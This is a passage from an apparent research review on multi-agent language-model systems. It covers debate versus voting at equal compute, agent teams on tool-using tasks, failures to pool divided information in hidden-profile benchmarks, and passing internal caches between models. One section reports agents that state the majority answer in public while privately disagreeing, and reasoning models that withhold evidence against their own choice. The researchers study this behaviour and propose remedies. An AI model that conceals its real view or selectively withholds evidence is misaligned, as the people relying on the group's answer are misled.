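The studies gave single systems different ways to use extra computing. Tran and Kiela's models reason at length before answering, so one agent could use more tokens by continuing its reasoning. Llama 3.1 doesn't reason this way, and it did worse when it repeatedly revised its answers than when it answered once. The alternative was to collect more answers and vote, which stopped helping at about ten answers.

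The tasks also differed. Each step in a multi-hop question depends on the one before, so if agents divide the work, one may lack information it needs from an earlier step. In a multiple-choice exam, reading several worked solutions may help an agent notice a mistake in one of them.

The two studies also measured computing budgets differently. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. Models read much faster than they write, so reading other agents' answers adds little running time even when it uses many tokens.

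Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment counted all tokens the model read or wrote. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, debate among copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the vote (95% interval from 2.8 to 11.8 points below). This contradicts the result for mixture-of-agents on the larger Llama. The size of the model, the number of layers or the way of counting computation could each explain the difference.

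In this experiment, the debating agents also ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Even if a debate is as accurate as a vote, it can therefore remove disagreement that would have given a user a reason to check the answer.

The choice of model can matter more than how the systems are arranged. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with a single answer per question, which took less computing than the largest of those arrangements.

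### Long tasks with tools

Tasks that involve searching the web, editing files and reacting to the results offer more work to divide among agents than exam questions do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks made up of such tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. The maximum number of steps was the same for a whole team as for a single agent.

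On financial analysis, a lead agent with helpers scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. This work was easy to divide because one helper could read the news while others studied company filings or the effects on operations. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, while teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. The single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

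On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a single agent scored 52.2%, while the teams scored 44.4% to 51.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once one agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. There are exceptions. On a set of office tasks, agents that talked directly to each other scored 66.4%, while a single agent scored 62.9%.

With the same number of steps, the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, by the paper's estimate. The teams' losses are therefore convincing, because they did worse despite using more tokens, but some of their gain on financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

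*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team of agents and a single agent the same number of calls to the model. The team's lead of 1.5 points could easily be chance (p = 0.80). When the team used two to three times as much computing as the single agent, the two tied at 73.9%.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a single agent with a team at the same spending on engineering tasks that can take many hours, and the team did better. On one task, speeding up a program for an AMD chip, a single agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had made the program 1.65 times as fast after spending $300. A team using the same model had made it 2.13 times as fast for the same amount.

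In another task, an agent and a team each improved an engine that runs a language model on Mac computers. Their results were close after each had spent $200. The agent was ahead on the workload it had been optimising, and the team was ahead on two others kept back for testing. The agent took the full 20 hours to spend that much, and the team took about eight. By the deadline the team had spent $509, and its engine was the fastest on all three workloads. The higher spending may still be worthwhile for someone who is short of time but not money. These comparisons seem to rest on one run of each system, so luck could have played a part.

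Adding agents can save time but greatly increase token use. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where agents improved the programs that control robots, larger groups succeeded sooner. Token use grew roughly in proportion to group size up to four agents, but rose sharply at eight.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the budget's size, as it did in Tran and Kiela's experiment. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a method for automated research that trailed the strongest alternative on all four tasks in a programming benchmark after using a quarter of the token budget, but led on all four by the end.

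Comparing systems at equal token counts and at equal spending can give different results when a team combines models with different prices. In July 2026, The Decoder reported Anthropic's figures for a team in which Claude Fable 5 planned the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carried it out. On BrowseComp, the team achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. A comparison at equal token counts would miss this saving because it would treat Sonnet and Fable tokens as equally expensive.

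## Pooling information that no single system holds

The council's notice and the customer list together show which route the van should take, but A has only the notice and B has only the list. Divided information like this is the strongest case for communication, since the data processing argument doesn't apply when no agent has the whole context. B can't learn that roadworks block Mill Bridge by studying its customer list for longer, and a vote among copies of B wouldn't help because they would all lack that fact.

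### Agreeing without pooling

Agents can agree completely without combining what they know. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities, receive different private information and update by Bayes' rule. Each knows what information the other might have received, but not what the other did receive. Aumann proved that their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

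The proof starts with all the situations that are compatible with what is common knowledge. They divide into groups whose members A can't tell apart, and in every group A's probability for the event is the same, say 70%. The event's probability over all the situations is an average of these figures, so it is also 70%. The same situations divide into groups whose members B can't tell apart, so by the same reasoning the probability over all of them equals B's figure, which must therefore be 70% too.

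The shared figure in the theorem may not reflect everything the two people know. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which it reflects nothing they have learned. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely in each case, so each agent holds one random bit, and the question is whether the bits match. Each agent puts the probability of a match at 50%, because it doesn't know what the other has seen. It would give the same figure if it had seen the other type of connector, so the listener learns nothing from hearing it. The agents agree at once, but however often they repeat the figure, they can't find out whether the connectors match until one of them names its connector.

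Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the uncertainty that remains after hearing the agents' probabilities with the uncertainty that remains after seeing all their evidence. Here, one bit of uncertainty remains after hearing the probabilities and none after seeing the evidence, so the probabilities lose all the relevant information. Adding confidence scores to answers, as Zhu and colleagues did in their debates, wouldn't help these agents because their scores would never vary.

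Probabilities are sometimes enough. Suppose three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three see an inspection that is right 75% of the time. A fault was as likely as not to begin with, and every reading now points to one. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent's sensor multiplies these odds by 7/3, so each agent arrives at 7 to 1 and reports 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, which is what someone with all the readings would conclude. For n agents, the rule is

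joint odds = (product of the agents' odds) / (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹.

This works because the sensors' errors are independent of each other for any given condition of the machine. The connectors are different, since seeing only one of them gives no evidence that they match.

Chu and Shen tested both kinds of task on two sizes of Qwen3.5 and on Gemma 4. On the sensor task, combining the two Qwen models' probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. In a harder version of the connector task, a product also had to meet an order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining probabilities, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

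### The hidden profile

In a hidden profile, the facts that every member of a group knows point to a wrong option, but the facts that members hold separately point to the right one when combined. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design in 1985 to study human groups. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies have found that groups talk substantially more about what all members know than about what only one member knows. Groups facing a hidden profile are also far less likely to find the right option than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

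*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents lead a village that has to evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or on foot along trails. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

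Each agent also has one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, which by itself suggests that people can still cross. The second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, but not how high the river is. Together, these facts mean that the bridge is about to flood. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The agents can rule out the tunnel only by combining these two facts. The mudslide covers only the trails, so the villagers should take the driveway to North Hill.

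GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them and they had not discussed them. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. With divided facts, agents chose correctly 8% to 22% of the time before discussion, depending on the model, because the facts they all had were misleading. After discussion they averaged 30.1%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among three options. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

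The models' results differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0%. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below what it scored alone with all the facts. A model that solved the tasks well on its own therefore didn't necessarily solve them well in a group.

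People also find these tasks hard. On three of the tasks, including the evacuation, 24 groups of four people chatted for up to 15 minutes:

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore reasoned better than people individually on these tasks but worked less well in groups, though the human sample is small.

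Larger groups mostly did worse. After discussion, groups of three scored 51.4%, groups of four 32.1%, groups of five 18.0%, groups of six 28.3% and groups of seven 2.3%. Each group size had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the differences. Scores would also probably fall with group size even if agents in larger groups behaved just as well, because the tasks are meant to require every private fact. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts are shared 51% of the time with three agents and 21% of the time with seven.

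### What keeps the facts hidden

A fact that only one agent holds is less likely to come up in discussion, even if no agent is biased against it. In the evacuation task, each agent has seven shared facts and one private one. Suppose each agent mentions two of its eight facts, chosen at random. A given private fact then comes up 25% of the time, compared with 68% for a given shared fact, which any of the four agents can mention. All four private facts come up in only about 0.4% of discussions.

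Li and colleagues' agents were in a similar position. They weren't told that others had different information, and they were asked to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent could learn which of its facts was private only by asking or by noticing that nobody else had mentioned it.

To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues changed one step at a time, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks. When every agent had to disclose all its information in the first round, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 96.7%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. When another agent summarised each round of an ordinary discussion, accuracy was only 10.0%, so forgetting earlier messages probably wasn't the problem. Longer discussions didn't help much either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20.

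Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't yet said. The test with forced disclosure shows that facts were missing from the discussions, but not whether agents failed to ask for them or failed to volunteer them. The transcripts give some evidence that agents failed to ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, wrote messages such as "Your point about the dam is new to me" and probed for missing facts, while weaker models quickly agreed on East Town.

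### Spreading a computation over many agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, reached a different diagnosis using tasks in which agents know the data is divided. They split the data for 30 algorithmic problems equally among 2 to 100 agents and let the agents decide what to send to whom. The easiest problems need only one summary from each agent, such as the largest number in its share. In the middle group, such as calculating running totals along a list, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer, and every agent has to produce the whole answer.

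The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. Combining these three methods with six team sizes and three open models gave 54 configurations and 1,620 runs. DeepSeek-V3.1's agents gave the right answer 36.9% of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B's 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B's 8.2%. No agent in a team of 50 or 100 solved any of the hardest problems.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rates were:

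| Number of shares | Easiest problems: one agent | Easiest problems: team | Hardest problems: one agent | Hardest problems: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The total amount of data grows with the number of shares, so the problems become harder for both the team and the single agent. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to coordination rather than difficulty, but the single agent's score on the hardest problems also fell, from 80% to 10%. Coordination accounts for the gap between the team and the single agent at each size, and that gap is already large with two agents.

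The agents often organised themselves sensibly. To find the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the agents communicate well but fail at combining what they receive. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the easiest problems scored 88.0% for partial correctness, although only 62.0% were right. But answers to these problems earn partial credit for being close to the truth, and an agent could easily get close with data from only 90 of 100 other agents.

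The researchers used the logs to classify about 300 runs, some of which had more than one problem. In 37.2% of runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In one run with 100 agents, for example, an agent submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of them, when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9% of runs, the agents ended with different answers. In 28.6%, an agent received all the data but still calculated wrongly, for instance answering 619 instead of 620.

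In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately studied the sorting problem, giving each agent one segment of a list. Success again fell sharply as teams grew. In some failures, agents followed different conventions or didn't finish consistently, problems that have little to do with missing numbers. If some agents sort upwards and others downwards, for example, the combined list will be wrong even if every segment arrives intact.

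### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

HiddenBench seems to show that agents can combine facts but don't share them, while Silo-Bench seems to show that they share facts but can't combine them. Chu and Shen's framework helps reconcile these findings by separating three requirements: the messages must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must select the right facts, and the receiver must use them correctly. Selection is hard in HiddenBench because agents don't know which of their facts are new to others, but using the facts only requires ruling out two places. In Silo-Bench, the agents know that everyone's data matters, but they may have to sort a long list without a mistake.

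The two diagnoses therefore mostly concern different stages, but they overlap. Answering after contacting 28 of 100 agents is a failure to collect facts, much like settling on East Town before anyone has mentioned the dam.

Chu and Shen produced both kinds of failure in one task. One agent had a repair manual that listed whether a machine needed service for each error code, and another knew which code had appeared. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. The pair was right in all 100 cases when the second agent stated the code first, because the first agent then knew which fact to send. When the first agent had to send as much of the manual as would fit, without knowing the code, the pair was right in 74. Stating the code first made no difference when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit in the message. But when the researchers sent a manual with 1,024 entries in this encoding, Qwen3.5-27B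 read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It was correct in all 25 when allowed eight times as many reasoning tokens, so the model had received the information but needed more computation to use it.

Different models can also fail at different stages of the same task. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran hidden-profile discussions with nine models in August and September 2026. They measured how often a team shared enough evidence to determine the right answer, and how often it then gave that answer. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the team's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, was better than the reasoning models at sharing evidence but worse at using it. The reasoning models shared less well because they tended to disclose evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence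 against it. More capable models may therefore need more help with sharing evidence and less with combining it.

### Joint decisions about menus and tasks

Answers in HiddenBench are either right or wrong, whereas *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that can be better or worse. It compares teams with single agents that have all the information. In one setting, two agents plan a dinner. One might know which ingredients are in the kitchen and the other what the guests like, and they must agree on a menu that the kitchen can make and the guests will enjoy. In a second setting, the agents receive incomplete descriptions of the guests in words instead of numbers. In a third, a leader assigns tasks to itself and two workers, each of which knows only its own resources and part of the common stock.

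There were 60 tasks in each setting. The table gives results for four of the seven models as a percentage of the best possible score, with the team first and the single agent second:

| Model | Menu from numbers | Menu from descriptions | Assigning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
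| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-5.1's performance barely fell when its agents had to exchange numbers, but it fell a great deal when they had to exchange incomplete descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini planned good menus alone but very poor ones in a team. When assigning tasks, however, GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7 did slightly better as teams, even though the single agent had more information. Wang and colleagues found cases in which discussion let agents notice and correct mistakes. The single agent had only one round to decide, while the teams had up to six, so the benefit may come partly from extra computation.

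In a further test, every member of the team had all the information. On task assignment, scores rose by 15.3 points for GPT-5.1, 34.3 for DeepSeek, 19.4 for GLM and 5.3 for GPT-4.1-mini. Because the discussion procedure stayed the same, these differences are the clearest measure of how much dividing the information lowers scores.

Agents can pool their information well and still not make full use of it. In some runs, they could use a program that calculates the best decision from their own estimate of the situation. When GPT-5.1 agents assigned tasks, the program's final suggestions scored 96.7% of the maximum, so the agents must have shared nearly everything important. But they never adopted those suggestions exactly, and the assignments they chose scored 76.1%.

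### Getting agents to share

The simplest remedy is to change the agents' instructions. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, telling agents that others might have different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The limit of one or two sentences per message may have kept agents from sharing more. Making one of the four agents argue against the others worked about as well, at 49.2%, but making two of them do so gave only 34.2%. Accuracy was much higher, at 96.7%, when every agent had to disclose everything at the start.

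Compulsory disclosure is easy when each agent has eight short facts but less practical when each has a thousand pages. For long material, someone has to decide what is worth sending, although agents can also combine the caches they computed from private documents. The summary of the published version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that a lighter procedure, in which each agent brings up new facts and challenges the group's leading guess, substantially closed the gap. Yang and colleagues substantially improved agents' success at sorting by having them exchange basic information about their data early and check the result before submitting it once.

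*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller to decide what to ask the agents. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The controller checks how uncertain and divided they are, and whether the last message added anything new. It can then ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a fact that nobody has mentioned. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, since it is the most likely to have facts it hasn't shared.

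Twelve models averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench with a controller that followed fixed rules, compared with 27% when agents took turns and 70% when each agent had all the facts but didn't discuss them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the newest models in the test, got every task right with the controller and 43.1% right by taking turns. The comparison favours the controller, though. Its scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it faced only 45 of the 65 tasks, while the other figures cover all 65. The system also checks a proposed step by trying out every possible step and having the agents respond to each, which uses far more computation than taking turns. Still, the gap is large, and accuracy fell most when the researchers stopped the controller from asking quiet agents for facts. This supports Li and colleagues' view that agents' failure to ask is a major part of the problem.

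Babu and colleagues also trained a controller, a very small neural network that learned which step improved the discussion most. It did worse than the fixed rules, averaging 77%, or 73% on tasks it hadn't seen in training. They didn't train the agents themselves to ask or disclose.

Mansuri and colleagues examined a different obstacle, which is that agents may hide their disagreement. They asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the group and once with an assurance that nobody would see it. Let c be the probability that an agent facing a majority against it states the majority's answer, and a the probability that it then gives this answer in private too. Agents that do state their own view may reconsider when others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the number of agents who are privately right is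 multiplied in each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

It grows only if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, or equivalently if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for instance, the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Instructions to answer honestly reduced hiding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. On HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks, discussion helped less the further c rose above this limit, though the pattern was unclear on a fourth set. Turning off a model's reasoning increased the benefit of discussion, mainly because it made the agents less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private.

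But having models state their private answers only partly solves the problem. When the researchers made four models always do this, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. The formula also counts only opinions, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when a team member disclosed a private clue.

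## Passing internal states instead of text

In the delivery example, A could send B the keys and values it computed while reading the council's notice. This saves A from writing a summary and B's model from processing the notice again, but it only works if B's model can use keys and values that another model computed.

### Handing over to a copy of the same model

Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, critic, refiner and solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text.

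The other three produce "latent thoughts". Normally a model samples a token at each step and uses that token's embedding as its next input. LatentMAS skips the sampling and feeds the last hidden state back in. In the earlier example, sampling "Station" would discard the ring road, whereas the hidden state may preserve some information about both.

The first layer expects embeddings, and hidden states from the last layer look rather different. LatentMAS therefore multiplies each hidden state by a matrix W before feeding it back. Every word in the vocabulary has an input embedding and also an output vector, which the model uses to score that word as the next token. Zou and colleagues calculate W, without any training, so that

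(output vectors) × W ≈ (input embeddings).

A hidden state that points towards the output vector for "Station" then becomes something close to the embedding of "Station". After repeated steps (accuracy peaked at about 40 to 80), the program takes the agent's keys and values from every layer and puts them before the next agent's own. The next agent can then attend to everything the previous agent read and to that agent's latent thoughts.

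With Qwen3-8B, a single agent scored 81.1% on GSM8K, a team exchanging text scored 92.3%, and LatentMAS scored 93.8%. On medical exam questions, the scores were 53.0%, 75.0% and 75.3%. The text team thus achieved nearly all of the improvement on these two benchmarks. LatentMAS scored clearly higher than the text team on one programming benchmark (74.6% to 69.5%) and was about four times as fast on average.

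Zou and colleagues call the handover lossless because they prove that it has the same effect as giving the next agent its predecessor's outputs directly. The proof also implies that the receiver could have computed everything in the handover from those outputs, so any advantage other than speed has to come from the latent thoughts.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* casts doubt on both parts of the method. Leaving the hidden states unchanged instead of multiplying them by a matrix made no significant difference on three benchmarks, although Zou and colleagues had measured gains of 2.3 to 5.3 points from their matrix. When the transfer between agents was removed, scores in maths and science stayed the same or improved. On programming tasks, the latent team beat a single agent, but a team using text did much better than both. A good score for the whole system is therefore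 weak evidence that its agents communicated, so some researchers now audit whether receivers use these messages.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pause one model partway through its layers, merge in another model's hidden state (also called an activation) and let the computation continue. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Interlat, which rescales the sender's last hidden states with a small trained network and places them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input.

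### Translating between different models

Two models may differ in their number of layers and the length of their keys. Even when these match, each model learned its own internal representations during training, so the same number in the same place can mean different things.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of models in *Cache-to-Cache*. Both models first read the same text. A program matches each receiver token to a sender token and pairs the models' layers from the last backwards. For each pair of layers, a small neural network computes an update from both models' keys and values and adds it to the receiver's cache. A learned gate for each layer switches the update on or off. During training, the two models stay fixed while the translator learns to make the receiver predict good responses.

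Qwen3-0.6B averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks by itself, 42.6% when Qwen2.5-0.5B sent it text, and 48.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B was the sender through Cache-to-Cache. With Cache-to-Cache and a second copy of itself as the sender, it still averaged 46.4%. About nine of the eleven points gained therefore didn't depend on another model's knowledge, and could have come from the extra training and the additional processing of the question.

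Adding the update to the receiver's cache was essential. When Fu and colleagues instead replaced the receiver's cache with a translation of the sender's, the average fell to 20.7%.

Cache-to-Cache can't help A and B in the delivery example, because they have read different documents and their tokens don't correspond. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) addresses both this problem and the size of the translator, which was 956 MB for two very small models. The basic version compresses keys and values together and needs about 4% of the space. The extended version, LCF-X, divides the sender's text into passages, condenses each passage into one summary key and value, and then condenses these into a single summary for each attention head. The translator uses that summary to update every position in the receiver's cache.

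In a test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B each received one of the necessary paragraphs and four irrelevant ones. The receiver's answer exactly matched the correct one 14.5% of the time without help, 20.5% with a text message of up to 200 tokens, and 25.3% with LCF-X. It also began answering after 48 milliseconds with LCF-X, compared with 410 with text. However, a receiver given all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8%. LCF-X can't have supplied more evidence than those paragraphs contain, so part of the gain probably came from training its translator on HotpotQA, since the other conditions had no such training.

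Another objection, raised in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), is that LCF-X condenses the sender's cache regardless of what the receiver already has, so a single summary must contain every fact the receiver might need. The paper's alternative, XKV, builds the message from both caches and lets each position in the receiver's text retrieve its own update.

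### Dense alignment

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much of a cache a receiver needs. They passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose 36 layers each store eight groups of keys and values, and set some of the 288 groups to zero. If the receiver had also read the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only ten groups intact, compared with 91.7% with all of them. If it hadn't read the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups intact and recovered only when most of the cache was intact. A test in which both models read the same text is therefore a poor measure of how well a cache carries information.

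This led them to translate the whole cache, which they call dense alignment. Many models record word order by rotating each key through an angle that grows with the token's position. Suppose the angle is 10° per position and part of the key for "Bridge" is (1, 0) before rotation. At position 9 the model stores (0, 1), although the word is the same. So the program undoes the sender's rotation, translates the key, and then applies the rotation the receiver would use at the key's new position. Values don't need this step because the models don't rotate them.

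It then matches layers by relative depth. If the sender has L layers and the receiver has M, the receiver's layer l uses the sender's layer l × L/M, rounded to a whole number. For example, with 40 layers in the sender and 36 in the receiver, layer 18 uses layer 20. Within each layer, each group uses the sender's group with the same number. Every group has one small neural network to transform its keys and another for its values, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the results.

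Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same general text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed itself. It does this over 30,000 steps by reducing the squared differences between the two. In the second phase, which takes 2,000 steps and uses maths and science questions, the translator learns to make the receiver write good solutions. The receiver wrote the example solutions for this phase beforehand, with access to the correct answers. During this phase, the receiver always sees the translated cache but sees the question only half the time.

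These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 sender and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 receiver:

| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Question and text message | Question and cache | Text message only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 28.0% | 91.4% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 63.2% | 83.4% | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 89.2% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 93.6% |
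| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 65.0% | 79.4% | 77.9% | 25.2% | 77.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 47.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% | 22.9% | 64.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 88.0% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 23.2% | 90.0% |

The last column is strong evidence that a translated cache can carry information, since the receiver had no other way of knowing the question. Cache-to-Cache got 0.4% on GSM8K in the same condition, which is unsurprising because the method is designed for two models that have both read the question.

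The comparison with a text message alone is less useful because the message contained the sender's reasoning but not necessarily the question. The scores near 23% on multiple-choice benchmarks are about what guessing would achieve. In practice, the sender could forward the question as text, and the receiver would then score at least as well as it does alone.

When the receiver could see the question, passing the cache worked better than passing text on the first three benchmarks for all six pairs of Qwen3 models tested. Those benchmarks cover the kinds of task in the second phase of training. Text worked better on MMLU-Redux for all six pairs and on MedQA for five.

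The size of some gains also makes it doubtful that the sender's knowledge produced them. A 14-billion-parameter receiver went from 46.4% to 86.0% on MATH-500 when paired with a 4-billion-parameter sender. That sender scores 44.2% on its own, and in this system it reads the problem but doesn't solve it. The translated cache may have worked partly as a learned instruction to reason step by step. Chen and colleagues could have tested this with a receiver that had equivalent training without a sender, but they don't report one.

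They also tried a three-agent version of HotpotQA. Agents A and B each read one of the two necessary documents before the question was asked. Agent C then received the question, some irrelevant documents and the translated caches. With 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, C gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% when A and B forwarded their full documents as text and 35.9% when C had all the documents from the start.

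C could therefore combine facts that no single agent held. Its lead over the text conditions is harder to interpret. Those two conditions contained the same evidence in different layouts, but their scores differed by 12 points, which suggests that this receiver was very sensitive to layout. The translator had also trained on about 20,000 HotpotQA questions, while the models reading text had no such training. With an 8-billion-parameter receiver, the cache's lead over reading everything directly was only 4.3 points.

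### Why similar keys aren't interchangeable

Chen's first training phase makes the translated cache resemble the receiver's own, but the receiver may still be unable to use it. Deng, Liu and Zhu demonstrated this in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026), using questions about short passages. The receiver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read each passage with the answer blanked out, while another copy of the model read the full passage. The receiver answered 18.0% of the questions correctly from the blanked passages and 66.5% when it read the full passages itself.

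Deng and colleagues then collected 6,000 keys that the receiver had computed while reading other texts, and replaced its true keys with the most similar of these. The substitutes had a cosine of 0.826 with the true keys. Cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The receiver got every question wrong. Six other models, with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, got at most 0.8% right in the same test.

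The explanation is softmax, the step in which attention turns the products of queries and keys into weights. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each product, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The weights always add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Suppose B's model has to find when Mill Bridge reopens. Its query is (10, 0), the key for "noon" is (0.8, 0.6), and the key for "ten", the shop's delivery deadline, is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of the query with these keys are 8 and 6, so "noon" gets e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 88%, of the weight.

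If the key for "noon" is replaced with (0.323, 0.946), which has a cosine of 0.826 with the original, its dot product with the query is only 3.2. "Noon" then gets 6% of the weight, and the model mostly takes in the value for "ten". Replacing the original key with (0.999, 0.045), which has the same cosine with it, instead raises the weight of "noon" to 98%. The weight depends on whether the key has moved towards or away from the query and on how close its competitors are, but the cosine measures only how far the key has moved.

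The receiver did much better when it kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's. It got 55.5% right without training, and 69.5% after training slightly adjusted how it computes queries, keys and values. The trained result is about as good as reading the full passage, since the three-point difference could be due to chance.

In the example, the sender's key would be weighted alongside the receiver's own two keys, whose products with the query are 8 and 6. If the sender's key has a product of 3, it gets 0.6% of the weight and does little harm, whereas a product of 9 gives it 71%. The receiver can therefore give little weight to a useless key and still benefit from a good one, but an irrelevant key can also happen to score highly. When the receiver could attend to eight senders' caches and only one sender had read the right passage, it got 7.0% right without training, fewer than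 with no help. Training raised this to 39.5%.

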